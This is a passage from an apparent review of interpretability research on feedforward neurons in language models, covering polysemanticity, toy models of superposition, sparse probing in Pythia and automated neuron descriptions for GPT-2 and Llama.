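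These findings are stronger evidence against calling the stored content "knowledge" than against the memory account. A dictionary indexed by country can list Rome under Canada without having an entry under Rome, so a key-value store would be expected to fail the reversal test. The synonym failures are more damaging to the memory account, because they suggest that keys depend on particular wordings. The plural neuron supports the view that features align with neurons. If a feature is any property of the input that the model represents, "goes with plural nouns" is a feature, and one neuron seems to carry much of it.

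Hong and colleagues (2025) later found some evidence for a stronger reading, though they weren't replying to Niu and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, they found neurons whose value vectors each promote one coherent concept. Removing such a neuron's contribution made the models worse at producing knowledge about its concept.

### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used those concept neurons as a starting point in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They accept that most neurons are polysemantic and try to separate each neuron's meanings. Their method, ROTATE, uses only the weights and never runs the model on text. It relies on kurtosis, the measure of outliers used above on the residual stream. When projected onto the vocabulary, a neuron with one clear meaning tends to give a few words very high scores and the rest scores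 near zero, so its kurtosis is high. Avrahamy and colleagues projected the concept neurons of Hong and colleagues this way, and the median one had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons in the same layers of Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE therefore looks for directions $v$ that are close to a neuron's weight vector $w$ but have higher kurtosis over the vocabulary. It rotates $w$ (strictly, it reflects it) to minimise

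$$-\lambda \log\!\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(E v)\big) \;+\; 1 - \cos(v, w) .$$

The first term rewards a direction that stands out for only a few words, and the second penalises moving away from the original neuron. After finding one direction, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the words that stand out in it and searches again, up to 50 times. Without the masking, it keeps finding the same channel.

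They tested this on 100 random neurons in each of four layers. For faithfulness, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the first set activated the neuron significantly more. For completeness, a language model saw a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from among five. The comparison was with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that supply a large dictionary of directions, from which the researchers chose those closest to the neuron's weights. The table gives the better of two such baselines:

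| Layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Chance scores are 0.17 to 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness. ROTATE scores highest throughout, although the autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they were trained to describe residual stream activations rather than neuron weights. In Gemma, more than half of ROTATE's channels failed the faithfulness test.

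The strongest evidence that the channels are separate parts of a neuron comes from removing them. Subtracting one channel from a value vector reduced that channel's words in text decoded from the vector by 87 to 90 percent. Subtracting a different channel of the same neuron increased those words by 14 to 24 percent on average.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma illustrates such a decomposition. Gemma's neurons are gated, so their activations can be negative. This neuron's activation reaches +2.76 on computer code with comparison and minus signs, where it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". It reaches −4.53 on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", where it promotes "until" and "wait". A list of its highest activations would show only the first of these two behaviors.

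Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions into one description per neuron and had a language model compare these with descriptions based on top activations. For inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation strength, ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons with the best activation-based method. On the strongest inputs, they roughly tied with a simpler method that combines top activations with vocabulary projections. Descriptions based on top activations seem to capture a neuron's peak behaviour well but miss much of its other behaviour.

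The number of channels isn't a count of a neuron's meanings, because the limit of 50 is a setting of the method. ROTATE also searches only for directions that favour particular words, so it will miss anything a neuron does that isn't tied to such words, such as tracking position in the text or adjusting the model's confidence.

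## Small networks whose features are known in advance

A method like ROTATE can split a neuron in Gemma or Llama into channels, but no one can check the result against the model's true features because nobody has a list of them. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features, builds synthetic inputs from them, trains a tiny network on those inputs and looks at where the network represents each feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used such models to find out when each feature gets its own dimension and when features share dimensions.

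### Storing more features than dimensions

Each input is a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes $x$ into $m < n$ hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden space. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that stands for how much a real feature would improve a model's predictions:

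$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

In one experiment the model had five features and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

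The loss explains the difference. When a single feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the loss is

$$I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2 .$$

The first term shrinks as the model represents feature $i$ better. The second is interference, the false signal that feature $i$ produces in the outputs for other features. ReLU turns negative interference into zero, so features whose directions are at least 90 degrees apart don't interfere with one another as long as they occur one at a time. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for $2m$ such directions, which is why two dimensions easily hold four features. In a pentagon, neighbouring features are only 72 degrees apart and do interfere. A slightly negative bias removes much of the false signal, and longer feature vectors make up for the true signal that the bias also removes.

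This model has no neurons in the sense used here. Rotating $h$ leaves $W^{\top}W$ unchanged, so the entries of $h$ are like the coordinates of the residual stream. The model shows why a network would use overlapping directions, but it can't show how those directions relate to neuron axes.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 1 with probability $p$, independently, and otherwise 0. The hidden layer has one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and the model's outputs for the two features are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one feature is 1, $h$ is 1 or −1 and both outputs are correct. If both are 1, they cancel, so $h$ and both outputs are 0. The total error is then 2, and this happens with probability $p^2$, so the average error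 is $2p^2$.

The alternative is to use $h$ for $f_1$ alone. Guessing 0 for $f_2$ then costs $p$ on average, and guessing its mean costs $p(1-p)$.

| $p$ | $f_1$ alone, guess 0 for $f_2$ | $f_1$ alone, guess the mean for $f_2$ | Both features share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Sharing gives a lower error than ignoring one feature and using the better guess for it when $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.01$ it cuts the error about fiftyfold, because the error from ignoring a feature falls in proportion to $p$, while the error from clashes falls with $p^2$. The threshold is lower if one feature matters less. If $f_2$ matters a tenth as much as $f_1$, ignoring it and guessing 0 gives an error of $0.1p$, while sharing gives $1.1p^2$, so sharing is better only below $p = 1/11$. The gain also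 depends on the ReLU in the readout. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of each feature at any $p$, which is no more in total than representing one feature alone.

Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature model across a grid of sparsities and importances. They found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving the extra feature the whole dimension. They compare this to a phase change in physics. The loss of each arrangement varies smoothly, but the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross.

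The trick needs a neuron whose value can be negative, so it works with a gated neuron but not a plain ReLU one. Suppose the gate's input is $f_1 + f_2$ and the other factor is $f_1 - f_2$. With Swish as the gate's activation function, the neuron's value is 0.73 when only $f_1$ occurs, −0.73 when only $f_2$ occurs, and 0 when both or neither occur. Neuron 9005 in Gemma looks like a natural example, since it has one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

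### When the hidden layer has neurons

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. This makes the hidden axes privileged, and one can read from $W$ which features each neuron represents. They gave the model ten features and five neurons, trained 1,000 copies at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature, and the model did not represent the other five. When features were present 20 to 50 percent of the time, three neurons stayed monosemantic, and the other two encoded three features in a kind of binary code. Below about 8 percent, every neuron was polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

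The weakness of this model is that it only copies its input, so it gains nothing from the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes the bias positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves their values unchanged.

A second model does need the nonlinearity, because it must output the absolute value of each feature, and its features range from −1 to 1. The direct solution uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons can compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly. Elhage and colleagues gave a 40-neuron network 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were present at least 30 percent of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. At 10 percent a few were slightly polysemantic, at 3 percent a small number were highly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all were polysemantic. In layers with both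 kinds of neuron, those for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

Many of the mixed neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and secondary features with small ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its primary feature, and the secondary features appear only at lower activations. A list of its top activations would therefore make it look monosemantic.

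The model also learned to share neurons asymmetrically between features. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - \tfrac12 b)$ and adds half of the result to the output for feature $a$ and twice the result to the output for $b$. When $a = 1$, the output for $a$ is correctly 1, but the output for $b$ is 4 when it should be 0. When $b = -1$, the output for $b$ is correctly 1, and the output for $a$ is 0.25 when it should be 0. Nearly all the interference is therefore from $a$ to $b$. Another neuron cancels it by pushing the output for $b$ far below zero whenever $a$ is positive, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The first neuron can't be explained correctly without the second, so listing the features each neuron responds to wouldn't reveal how this network works.

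### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why a feature gets a whole dimension, a share of one, or nothing. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2} .$$

The sum includes $j = i$, so a feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity $\tfrac12$, and each corner of a pentagon has $\tfrac25$. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

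At the best allocation, extra capacity reduces the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$, for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving a little capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss faster than $\lambda$ all the way up to that point, and gets no capacity if even the first small amount reduces the loss more slowly than $\lambda$. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, because with increasing returns it is always better to give one feature a full dimension than to give two features half a dimension each.

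Scherlis and colleagues solved one model completely. Its target is $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the network can only add up the squares of $m$ linear combinations of the inputs. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i \big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 ,$$

where $k$ is the kurtosis of the features. A higher kurtosis gives more weight to representing the features and relatively less to interference. The solution is that feature $i$ shares when

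$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda .$$

At $k = 3$, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, this range is empty, and every feature gets all or nothing. Sparse features have higher kurtosis. A feature that is nonzero with probability $p$, and then takes one of two opposite values, has kurtosis $1/p$. Sharing is therefore possible when $p < 1/3$, and at $p = 0.05$ it occurs for importances from roughly $0.1\lambda$ to $\lambda$.

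Like the first model of Elhage and colleagues, the quadratic model has no privileged axes, because a sum of squares is the squared length of a vector, which rotation doesn't change. The model therefore explains why features share dimensions but not why they would line up with neurons. However, Scherlis and colleagues found that the same diagram of dedicated, shared and ignored features roughly predicts what two-layer networks with other activation functions do.

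In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the feature vectors of a toy model had lengths close to either 1 or 0, and frequent features were better represented. Changing the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed how many features the model kept.

### Sharing by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) showed that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In its toy model, random initial weights make each feature slightly stronger in one neuron than in the rest. A penalty on total activation enlarges this difference until a single neuron represents the feature. If two features start out strongest in the same neuron but with opposite signs, that neuron can end up representing both.

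With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. Each pair has a $1/m$ chance of sharing a leading neuron and a one-half chance of having opposite signs there, so the expected number of accidents is about $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, this formula predicts 64 accidents with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096, and experiments over that range agreed with it. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature. Widening a layer therefore removes accidents only gradually, whereas the pressure to store more features than there are neurons should end once each feature can have its own neuron.

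The set-up makes accidental sharing of neurons more likely because each training input contained exactly one feature. Two features on the same neuron never occurred together, so sharing caused no interference and there was no training pressure to separate them. If features did occur together, they would interfere, and accidental sharing would probably be rarer.

### Storing features and computing with them

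A layer stores a feature if a later part of the network can read its value back, and computes a feature if it produces a new one, such as "French and about cooking" from "French" and "about cooking". The distinction matters for the feedforward layer because its function is to compute. *Compressed Computation* (2025) criticises the computation in the models of Elhage and Scherlis and their colleagues as largely trivial.

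*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder task of computing the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features, each 0 or 1, when only a few are active at once. A single neuron can compute one AND, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, but with one neuron per pair, a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons. The paper instead connects each neuron to a random subset of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its features are active. The AND of features 3 and 8 is then the average output of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all of these neurons fire. If only feature 3 is active, one of them fires only if it is also connected to some other active feature, which is rare, and averaging makes the effect small. Every neuron in this network is polysemantic by design, yet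 all the answers are accurate to within a chosen error $\varepsilon$.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing costs far more than storing. Their argument counts bits. A network design that can produce any ordered list of $m'$ given ANDs, depending on its weights, must have weights that say which list it is. There are $m'!$ orderings, which takes about $m' \log m'$ bits. A layer with $n$ neurons and $n^2$ weights, each with a fixed number of bits, can hold about $n^2$ bits, so $n^2$ must be at least of the order of $m' \log m'$. The main bounds, leaving out constant factors, are:

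| Task, with few features active at once | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Store $m'$ features | $\log m'$ are enough |
| All pairwise ANDs of $m$ features, one input coordinate each (Hänni and colleagues) | $\log^8 m\,/\,\varepsilon^2$ are enough |
| The same with inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | $\sqrt{m}\,/\,\varepsilon^2$, times powers of $\log m$, are enough |
| Any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | at least $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ |
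| The same, by explicit construction (Adler and Shavit) | $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ are enough |

The smaller neuron counts for computing all pairwise ANDs are consistent with the lower bound, because that task is fixed in advance and the weights don't have to specify it. Adler and Shavit's bound implies that $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. For 4,096 neurons, with the constant set to 1, that is 1.4 million features, or about 340 per neuron. A layer can compute far fewer features in superposition than it can store, but its neurons can still be highly polysemantic.

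The formulas describe very large networks and can be misleading at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log^8 m$ is $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair. Hänni and colleagues also proved that a suitable linear readout can recover all the pairwise ANDs even from wide networks with random weights. Finding such a feature in a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that later layers use it.

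Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about whether training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features and got a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up accidentally mixed the features linearly, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. A network trained on squared error without the mixing handled only half the features.

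Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a different result by raising errors to the fourth power. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. This may be because spreading error across features reduces the fourth-power loss much more than the squared loss. If a network gets one feature right and misses another by 1, both losses are 1. If it misses both by 0.7, the squared loss is 0.98 and the fourth-power loss is 0.48. Language models train on neither loss, so this experiment can't show which solution they learn.

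### Neurons that specialise on clusters

In all these models, features occur independently or one at a time. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used data that fall into clusters, each with a different rule, and found that many neurons specialise in a single cluster.

In the main experiment, the inputs have 60 coordinates and come from a mixture of 25 Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. Cluster $c$ is centred at 1 on coordinate $c$ and at 0 on all others. For an input from cluster $c$, the target is a function of coordinate $25 + c$ alone, such as a sine or a cubic, plus a little noise. The remaining ten coordinates are irrelevant. To predict well, a network has to identify an input's cluster and apply that cluster's rule, without being given cluster labels. The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and were trained on 500,000 examples.

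Abedsoltan and colleagues measured two properties. If $\mu_c$ is the centre of a cluster and $v_c$ the direction its rule uses, a neuron with weight vector $w$ is specialised when

$$\max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w\cdot\mu_c)^2 + (w\cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w\rVert} \ge 0.9 ,$$

that is, when its weights lie almost entirely in the plane of one cluster's two directions. For a gated neuron, both input vectors must lie near the same cluster's plane. The monosemanticity score of a specialised neuron is the share of its total squared activation that comes from its own cluster. A neuron that fired equally on all 25 clusters would score 0.04. A second experiment had 50 clusters whose directions overlapped.

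| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Mean score, 25 clusters | Specialised, 50 clusters | Mean score, 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 22% | 0.97 |
| GELU | 78% | 0.44 | 75% | 0.66 |
| ReGLU (gated ReLU) | 44% | 0.95 | 75% | 0.99 |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 0.67 | 40% | 0.66 |

The percentages are of active neurons, meaning those that account for 99.9 percent of the total weight in the layer's output. Randomly oriented weights would give almost no specialised neurons, so training clearly produces them. But the mean scores cover only specialised neurons. Multiplying the share of active neurons that were specialised by the share of those that got more than half their activity from one cluster gives the share that met both conditions. For ReLU this was about 10 percent with 25 clusters and 22 percent with 50, for ReGLU about 42 and 75 percent, and for SwiGLU about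 41 and 27 percent.

Both gated networks also needed less data than the ungated ones to reach a given accuracy. The effect of gating on monosemanticity is less consistent. ReGLU scored highest throughout, but SwiGLU, the type most current language models use, was level with ReLU in one experiment and well below it in the other. ReGLU probably did better than SwiGLU because ReLU can set a gate to exactly zero on inputs from other clusters, whereas Swish lets a small negative value through.

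The first of two theorems concerns a ReLU network that starts with very small weights and trains on an idealised version of these data. Early in training, almost surely, every neuron's weights turn towards the plane of a single cluster. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron's weights move towards a direction that correlates with the target, and the only stable maxima of this correlation belong to single clusters. Since each neuron's cluster is random, $K\log(K/\eta)$ neurons are enough to cover all $K$ clusters with probability at least $1-\eta$. For 25 clusters and a 1 percent risk of missing one, 196 neurons are enough.

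This theorem proves that neurons specialise, but not that they are monosemantic. The coordinate that matters in cluster $c$ also varies in every other cluster, so a neuron that reads it will also fire there unless something switches it off. A neuron can therefore have well-aligned weights and still score 0.4.

The second theorem shows that a network can learn the target from fewer examples than certain kernel methods. As the number of clusters $K$ grows, the best-fitting network of suitable size needs on the order of $K^7$ examples. A kernel method that uses one set of important directions for all the data keeps a substantial error with any polynomial number of examples, even if it is given the right directions. Each cluster uses its own direction, and together these directions span half the dimensions of the input space, so the full set doesn't identify which one to use for a given input.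 The proof constructs a good network from specialised neurons, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds that network or that every good network has specialised neurons.

### From toy models to language models

The results on superposition and on specialisation are compatible. Abedsoltan and colleagues gave their networks 82 to 164 neurons per cluster, and each input came from only one cluster. With that many neurons available, the capacity account doesn't predict that features must share neurons. A language model's layer probably has many more features per neuron. Adler and Shavit cite a study in which researchers extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet and considered even that number far too low.

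Toy models show that a polysemantic neuron can be part of the best solution available, even when the features are perfectly distinct, so it need not be a mistake by the training process or by the person interpreting it. They also suggest that in larger models, common and important features should be more likely to have their own neurons, while rare ones should share. Elhage and colleagues found that their models placed features in opposite directions if they never occurred together and at right angles if they usually did. The features that share a neuron should therefore mostly be ones that seldom appear together in the same text.

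The numerical thresholds don't transfer to language models because they depend on how often features occur, how much each one matters and which ones occur together, and nobody knows these quantities for a language model. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

A polysemantic neuron also does not establish superposition, because it could instead result from a rotation of perfectly separate features or from an accident of initialisation. Shi and colleagues note that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some indirect evidence for superposition in real models comes from how loss changes with width. One toy theory predicts that loss falls in inverse proportion to a model's width, an exponent of 1, and a fit to open language models gave 0.91. But that analysis treats tokens as the features and examines the model's output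 layer, so it provides little evidence about feedforward neurons.

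## Surveys of neurons in Pythia and GPT-2

The toy models suggest that a language model should give common, important features their own neurons and make rare features share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for both kinds of neuron in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, trained on the same text in the same order. It started with features and searched for neurons that matched them in seven of these models, from one with 70 million parameters and 12,288 feedforward neurons to one with 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI started with the neurons instead and had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

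### Probes limited to k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as "this text is French", from a model's activations. If a probe can use every neuron in a layer, its success shows that the layer contains the information but not which neurons carry it. A $k$-sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons. Gurnee and colleagues mostly used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the feature as

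$$P = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(c + \sum_{i\in S} w_i a_i\Big), \qquad |S|\le k .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $c$. With $k=1$, the probe checks which side of a threshold one neuron's activation is on.

The hard part is choosing $S$. A layer of the 1-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons, which makes about 92 billion possible sets of three. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between tokens with the feature and tokens without it. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with slower methods using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). These are averages over features and models, taking the best layer each time:

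| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Search for the provably best set, with a time limit | 0.831 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron does nearly as well as eight. But eight random neurons also do fairly well, so many neurons carry a little information about a typical feature, and a middling score doesn't mean much.

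There were over 100 features, divided into ten groups. They included the language of European Parliament speeches, the programming language of source files, parts of speech, LaTeX formatting, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation or whether they are alive.

### "Social security" in the early layers

For 21 phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors", Gurnee and colleagues collected passages ending in the phrase and passages ending in a word pair that shared only one word with it. They found many single neurons whose activations separated the two sets almost perfectly. When they tested these neurons on a much wider range of text, the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven". When they searched 10 billion tokens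 for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe".

A model can still use such neurons by adding up their activations. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer of the 1-billion-parameter model that respond to "social security" and mostly ignore pairs containing only "social" or only "security". Each neuron also responds to many other inputs, some of them more strongly, but these inputs differ from neuron to neuron. Suppose each neuron has a value of 2 on "social security" and 3 on an unrelated phrase that the other two ignore. The three neurons then sum to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for each unrelated phrase. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" from all other observed token pairs almost perfectly.

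Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at a given token, so two are never present at once and the model only has to distinguish a present pair from an absent one. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

They also looked for a trace of superposition in the weights. Their idealised model places $n$ mutually exclusive features at equal angles around a circle of radius $\alpha$ and recovers them with a ReLU and a bias $b$. Exact recovery requires

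$$\alpha^2\Big(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

For 5 features this gives $\alpha \approx 1.2$ and $b \approx -0.45$, and for 20 features $\alpha \approx 4.5$ and $b \approx -19.4$. More features require larger weights and more negative biases, and this combination was most pronounced in roughly the first quarter of Pythia's layers. On its own, this is weak evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the construction describes features stored in the residual stream, that it has as many neurons as features, and that something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

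### French, Go and patents in the middle layers

The best candidates for monosemantic neurons were context neurons, which respond to a property of a whole passage, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for the passage's label. They found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active almost only in French text, in Go code, or in US patent documents. These neurons appear to help resolve ambiguous tokens. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code.

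Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the model's loss in the matching context and barely changed it in other contexts. This is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the model uses the neuron. In the smallest model, zeroing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average increase was 0.2 percent, perhaps because larger models have other neurons that do similar work.

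Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic but say this would be extremely difficult to prove. Many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments, and the French neuron also activates on French names in non-French text. These cases could be exceptions, or the features could differ slightly from their labels. Ruling out a very rare second feature would require checking billions of tokens.

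Some features did not have their own neuron. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to distinguish true from false factual statements with 90 percent accuracy. Some neurons tracked people's gender and occupation and whether they were alive, but removing these neurons one at a time hardly affected the model's answers about those facts.

### What changes with size

On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but the trend varied by type of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little, and some of the simplest text features were more concentrated in the smallest models.

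Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the rarer features and can give some of them their own neurons, and that they can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code, and emphatic online posts. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then score worse on the larger model, even though its neurons are more specific. The trend in probe scores is therefore a poor measure of whether neurons become more monosemantic with size. All seven models also come from one family, and even the largest is small by current standards.

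### Why a good one-neuron probe isn't proof

A probe's score depends on what the neuron is tested against. The neurons for word pairs looked excellent because the comparison passages contained only similar pairs.

Random comparison text has a different problem: it makes rare features very hard to detect. Suppose a neuron fires on every token in a paper's title and on 1 percent of all other tokens. If titles make up 26 percent of the test data, precision is $0.26/(0.26+0.0074)$, or 97 percent, and F1 is 0.99. If titles make up only 0.5 percent of tokens in ordinary use, the same neuron's precision falls to $0.005/(0.005+0.00995)$, or 33 percent, which means two-thirds of the tokens it fires on are not in titles.

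Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that predicted paper titles with an F1 above 0.95, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, so the neuron may well have a single meaning that is broader than its label. The F1 score would have been the same if the other activations had been unrelated.

Nor does it prove superposition when a one-neuron probe performs poorly. "Is an athlete" might be spread over several neurons because each one covers a different sport. "Is a living female soccer player" might need three neurons because it combines three features that each have their own neuron. Labels can also be wrong in ways that can't be seen from any score. The neurons that responded to the names of particular kinds of athlete also responded to most other words about the sport, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to be about Canada.

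### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

Probing can find only features that somebody thought to look for. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, avoided this by having GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a description.
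2. GPT-4 sees only the description and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

A perfect description would score 1, and one that predicts nothing would score about 0. The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervention, replacing the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much GPT-2's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula as

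$$1 - \frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron held at its mean}} .$$

This is more informative than a correlation because it measures whether the description captures what affects the model's output. But it takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most neurons scored badly. The average score was 0.151, a correlation that accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance in a neuron's activations. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and describes most of these as "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger subject models.

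A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because its one meaning is hard to put into a short phrase, or because GPT-4 missed the pattern. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so some low scores are due to its poor descriptions. The score of 0.151 therefore does not measure how many neurons are monosemantic.

High scores are not fully reliable either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly, by checking whether a neuron fires on all and only the text its description covers, and whether changing the neuron changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing their neurons had little or none of the predicted effect.

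### Automatic description since 2023

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, applied the approach to all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Generating and scoring this many descriptions with GPT-4 would have been too slow, so they trained cheaper models to write the descriptions and simulate the activations. This cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, these descriptions had an average score of 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score.

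The scores of 0.151 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for Llama don't show how much more interpretable Llama's neurons are, because the text and the simulator changed along with the subject model. When Choi and colleagues used a simulator without special training, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's descriptions scored 0.34. The scores also came mostly from strong activations, since each test used a neuron's 20 top excerpts and only 5 random ones.

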